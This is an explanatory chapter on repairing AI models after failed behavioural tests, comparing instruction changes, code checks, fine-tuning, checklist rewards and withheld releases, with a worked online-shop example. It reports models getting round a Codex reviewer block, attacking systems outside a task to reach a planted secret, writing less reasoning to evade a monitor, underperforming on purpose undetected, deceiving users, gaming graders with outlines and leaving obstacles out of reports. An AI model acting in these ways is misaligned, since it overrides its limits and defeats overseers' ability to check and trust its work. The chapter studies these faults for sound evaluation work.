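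Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading repairs, so they retested the chosen ones with Petri's simulated conversations, which they had not used to make the choice. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every fault.

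## Correcting general-purpose models after a failed test

Most companies that use a chat model rent it from a provider, so they can't retrain it as researchers retrained BERT. When it fails a test, they can rewrite its instructions or add checks on its inputs and outputs, and some providers let customers fine-tune a copy. Changing the reward in reinforcement learning requires access to the weights and a lot of computing power. Only the developer can decide to withhold the model. These options get more expensive in roughly the order listed.

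The online shop's assistant from the earlier example needs this kind of repair. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. When a customer tried to return a kettle after 45 days and mentioned ten years of loyalty, the assistant declined the return in only 6 of 20 conversations.

### Changing the instructions

The shop can add a sentence to the assistant's instructions, test it the same afternoon, and delete it if it does harm. The sentence applies to every conversation that includes it, but the model may not follow it.

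Clearer instructions can greatly reduce failures. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave the model simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 after the institute rewrote them to rule out internet use more explicitly. The model often wrote in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated, so these rates may not match its behaviour on real systems.

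OpenAI tried a broader instruction on agents in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales applications. This "confirmation policy" told the agent when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before certain purchases. The table shows how often the agents caused each kind of harm.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
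|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| All kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented four fifths of the unauthorised transactions by Sol, the older model, but less than two fifths of its data leaks. It did not reduce Astra's leaks. Astra without the policy also did better than Sol with it, which suggests that training helped more here than the policy instruction did. A team that adds such a policy should also count how often the agent asks for approval it doesn't need.

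Editing a prompt can raise accuracy on one kind of text and lower it on another. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 classify text as toxic or non-toxic. With the newest model, moving a short instruction from before the text to after it raised accuracy on GitHub discussions from 63.8% to 79.3%, but lowered accuracy on general internet comments from 68.8% to 51.8%. Newer models may be less sensitive to where an instruction is placed, but a developer can only find out by running the whole test suite after each edit, not just the failed test.

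### Testing again when the provider updates the model

An instruction that works today may fail after the provider replaces the model. Customers can sometimes choose when to switch, but a provider can also change the model without changing its name. Ma, Yang and Kästner treated each pair of their five models as a possible update and tried four prompts on both kinds of text. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons, usually by more than five points.

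The best prompt could change as well. On the internet comments, a prompt with a detailed description of toxicity scored 92.8% with the June 2023 model and 73.3% with the September version. A short instruction with two examples rose from 77.4% to 82.0%. A developer who had chosen the detailed prompt in June and kept it would then have had the worse of the two.

These accuracy figures mostly reflect false alarms, because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the models with any prompt. Of the GitHub discussions, 42.5% were toxic, and these accounted for 90% of the new errors. An update could therefore make a moderation tool miss more abuse while its average accuracy barely changed.

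About 64% of the new errors were on texts where the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so watching only the cases where its answers varied would not have avoided the problem either.

The three researchers recommend testing by slice, limiting how far each slice's score may fall, and recording which prompt ran on which model. The limit has to allow for chance. Suppose a slice has 100 cases and the model has an independent 5% chance of failing each one. Even if an update changed nothing, the score would fall by three points or more about one time in five. With 20 such slices and a three-point limit, at least one score would fall far enough to reach the limit after nearly every harmless update. A team can use larger slices or wider limits, or rerun a slice before acting on a fall.

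### Putting a check around the model

The shop can use ordinary code to compare the delivery date with today's date before it opens a return. This check doesn't depend on the model following instructions, and it keeps working after the model is updated. Anyone who controls the software around the model can add one. Code can't recognise behaviour such as flattery or dangerous advice, so another model has to check for it, and that model makes mistakes as model graders do.

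A check can also hide a fault in the model. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, including some without the classifiers that normally screen conversations about biology. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without these classifiers rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. Versions with all the production safeguards refused them every time, so tests of the finished product would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on that task, even with the classifiers off. A team should test the model with and without its checks, because if a check fails, the team has only the model itself to rely on.

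Agents can also try to get past a check. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a second model reviews certain risky commands and can block them. In a test that began just after a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. It usually tried a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did not try to get round the block in any run.

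Some monitors scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI found that telling Astra about such a monitor could make it write less reasoning, which occasionally let it escape detection. When instructed to underperform on a test, it could also do so without setting off monitors designed to catch this.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour without a longer prompt, but it can disturb other behaviours in the ways the last two sections described. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model, and so can the provider's customers for some commercial models. The newest models may not support it. For example, TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported.

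Training a model on good example answers can make it worse instead of repairing it. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, to imitate a model from the same family with ten times as many weights. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers to difficult user requests with GPT-4's, fell from 51.3% to 32.6%. It also became worse at following detailed instructions.

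Imitation worked better on a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary chat conversations raised the share of FollowBench requests on which the model met every constraint from 38.8% to 55.8%, but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 19.6% to 8.8%.

### Turning a checklist into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many requests, each answer gets a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A program can compute the reward for a mathematics problem with a known answer. For open-ended requests, developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single number, so developers can't easily tell why an answer scored high or low.

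Viswanathan and colleagues replaced that number with a checklist for each request:

1. Four small models answer the request, some better than others. A larger model reads the answers and lists the ways they could fail. It writes the list as yes-or-no questions and gives each a weight of up to 100.
2. The model in training writes two answers to the same request.
3. The larger model scores each answer on each question from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the average counts. If a short program can settle the question, such as whether a certain word appears, its verdict of 0 or 100 is averaged with the larger model's score.
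4. The scores for each answer are combined into a weighted average.
5. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs whose answers differ most on at least one question, and train the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each.

For weights *w_j* and scores *s_j*, the combined score is

score = Σ_j *w_j* *s_j* / Σ_j *w_j*

The shop's rubric for the late kettle return could become such a checklist, with weights of 100 for declining the return, 75 for stating the 30-day limit and 25 for mentioning the manufacturer's guarantee. A reply that scores 95, 100 and 0 on these points has a weighted average of (9,500 + 7,500 + 0)/200, or 85. One that accepts the return but covers the other two points well might score 5, 80 and 100, which gives 45. Training would favour the first reply, although it leaves out the guarantee.

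*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that the usual reward for a mathematics problem is a special case of such a list, with one question, a weight of 1 and a score of 0 or 1.

The next table compares ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models, and the "single grade" comes from the same large model without a checklist. The first three benchmarks test how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two test general conversation. All figures are percentages.

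| Training | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Single grade | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only the checklist avoided lowering scores on any of the five benchmarks. Its strict score on IFEval hardly changed, though, and the gain was clear only under more lenient scoring (from 75.0% to 77.3%). Skywork did better than the checklist on both conversational benchmarks. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for following detailed instructions, but not for the general quality of replies.

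Checklists based on flawed answers also worked better than checklists that the larger model wrote from the request alone, which raised the FollowBench score to only 72.8%. This is a good argument for behavioural testing, because the flaws in real answers were a better guide to what to reward than the request was.

The method requires a lot of computation. Scoring answers to 130,000 requests took about four days on eight specialised processors. Scoring each answer five times instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but gains on FollowBench were less consistent. Checklists were poor at judging safety. On a benchmark of human preferences, they picked the preferred answer in 71.4% of safety cases, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. The researchers warn that the method doesn't replace safety training.

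A developer can reward a model both for meeting a checklist and for matching known answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining the two worked better than using either alone. In other work, criteria penalised faulty steps in mathematical reasoning even when the final answer was right, whereas a reward for the answer alone would have accepted them.

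### When the model learns to satisfy the grader

In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the trained model sometimes wrote an outline instead of an answer. An outline can touch on every item of a checklist without being useful to the person who asked. In response, the researchers added the same maximum-weight requirement to every checklist, that a reply must address the request directly, contain no padding and suit its context.

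The individual checks also missed errors. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, a program and the large model grading without a checklist both gave the full 100 points to a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, the model gave the jumble zero. Averaging the program's score with the model's checklist score would have given the jumble 50 and the correct translation nearly 98, which was enough to rank them correctly.

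Longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, which is a problem for tests as well as for training. OpenAI therefore adjusts scores on HealthBench Professional, a rubric-based test of answers for clinicians. It takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000:

adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000)/500

A fixed length penalty lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8, with answers averaging 3,818 characters. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and its score dropped from 68.2 to 64.7. Its lead therefore grew from 11.0 to 12.9 points. The penalty is crude, since some questions need long answers, but it removes most of the benefit of padding.

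### How OpenAI keeps some tests out of training

A laboratory that trains a model on the tests it failed needs different tests to judge whether the training worked. OpenAI used attacker models to write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give harmful help, and trained GPT-6 Astra to resist them. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had produced no training data. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing as regression tests, and used conversations that users had flagged for factual errors to check whether the new model repeated them.

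OpenAI built some of its alignment tests only after Astra's training had finished. In one, an agent gets a warning or is denied access during a task. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Building a test late keeps its cases out of training, although the developers may still have trained the model on similar situations.

Another test followed an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, which arose from difficult problems in a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems, in which the model had to find a secret, and planted a second copy of the secret in a system outside the task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had not trained Astra on planted secrets, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the result is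 some evidence that those penalties also affected Astra's behaviour here.

The UK AI Security Institute tested a related behaviour in its hacking exercises. Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs where the instructions did not rule out the internet. A perfect score on a developer's own test is therefore a weak guide to behaviour in similar situations, even when the test was not used in training. The evaluation company Apollo Research also found that, at Astra's highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in about half of samples. For this reason, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

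To see how the models behave in ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, but it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

OpenAI has also had to correct later models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company as saying that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and that it had responded by adjusting when they refuse high-risk requests.

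### Withholding the release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected the model to improve mainly at working without human help. These faults would do most harm in that kind of work, because nobody is watching each step.

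Withholding a model protects customers from its faults, but the developer's own staff may already be using it. For this reason, OpenAI had required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it as a coding agent. Withholding a model also leaves customers with an older one that has its own faults, and the developer still has to repair the new model or train another. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor.

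A bad test result doesn't always stop a release. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and that OpenAI released it anyway. In 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 while still developing better tests of how the model responded to people in distress. Those people used the launch version until an October update, which reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

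Releasing a model first and repairing it later may be reasonable if the fault is mild and the developer can correct it quickly, but it is hard to justify when a single failure could do lasting harm. A developer can make its release decision more credible by writing down, before testing begins, which results would block the release. After the sycophancy update, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block releases.

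### One late return, five repairs

In this invented comparison, the shop tries each choice on its assistant, and a cooperative provider does the training. The shop tests every version on 200 new conversations of each kind. A conversation passes only if the assistant takes the right action and describes it truthfully.

| Repair | Late returns | Returns within 30 days | Other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
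| None | 32% | 97% | 96% |
| New instruction: "Never accept a late return, whatever the customer says" | 86% | 84% | 95% |
| Date check in code | 90% | 97% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning on 300 refusals of late returns | 97% | 71% | 92% |
| Checklist reward, with both kinds of return in training | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Taking returns away from the assistant | Staff handle them | Staff handle them | 96% |

The instruction made the assistant more likely to refuse customers who pleaded their case, including some who were within the 30 days. Fine-tuning had the same effect, but more strongly, because every training example ended in a refusal. If the shop had tested only late returns, it would have chosen fine-tuning.

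The date check blocked every late return. In the remaining failures, the assistant told the customer it had opened a return that the check had in fact blocked. The shop can send the assistant the reason for the block so that it can explain the decision, and then test again.

With 200 conversations, a difference of up to about four points between two versions could be due to chance, so the shop can't tell whether the checklist reward did any harm. It would also need more conversations to be sure that fine-tuning had damaged the handling of other messages.

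The shop should choose the date check. The checklist reward did slightly better on late returns, but it cost far more, and the provider would have to repeat the work for each new model. Until the check is ready, staff can handle returns. If the assistant had instead been flattering customers, no date check could have caught it, and the shop would have had to start with the instructions.
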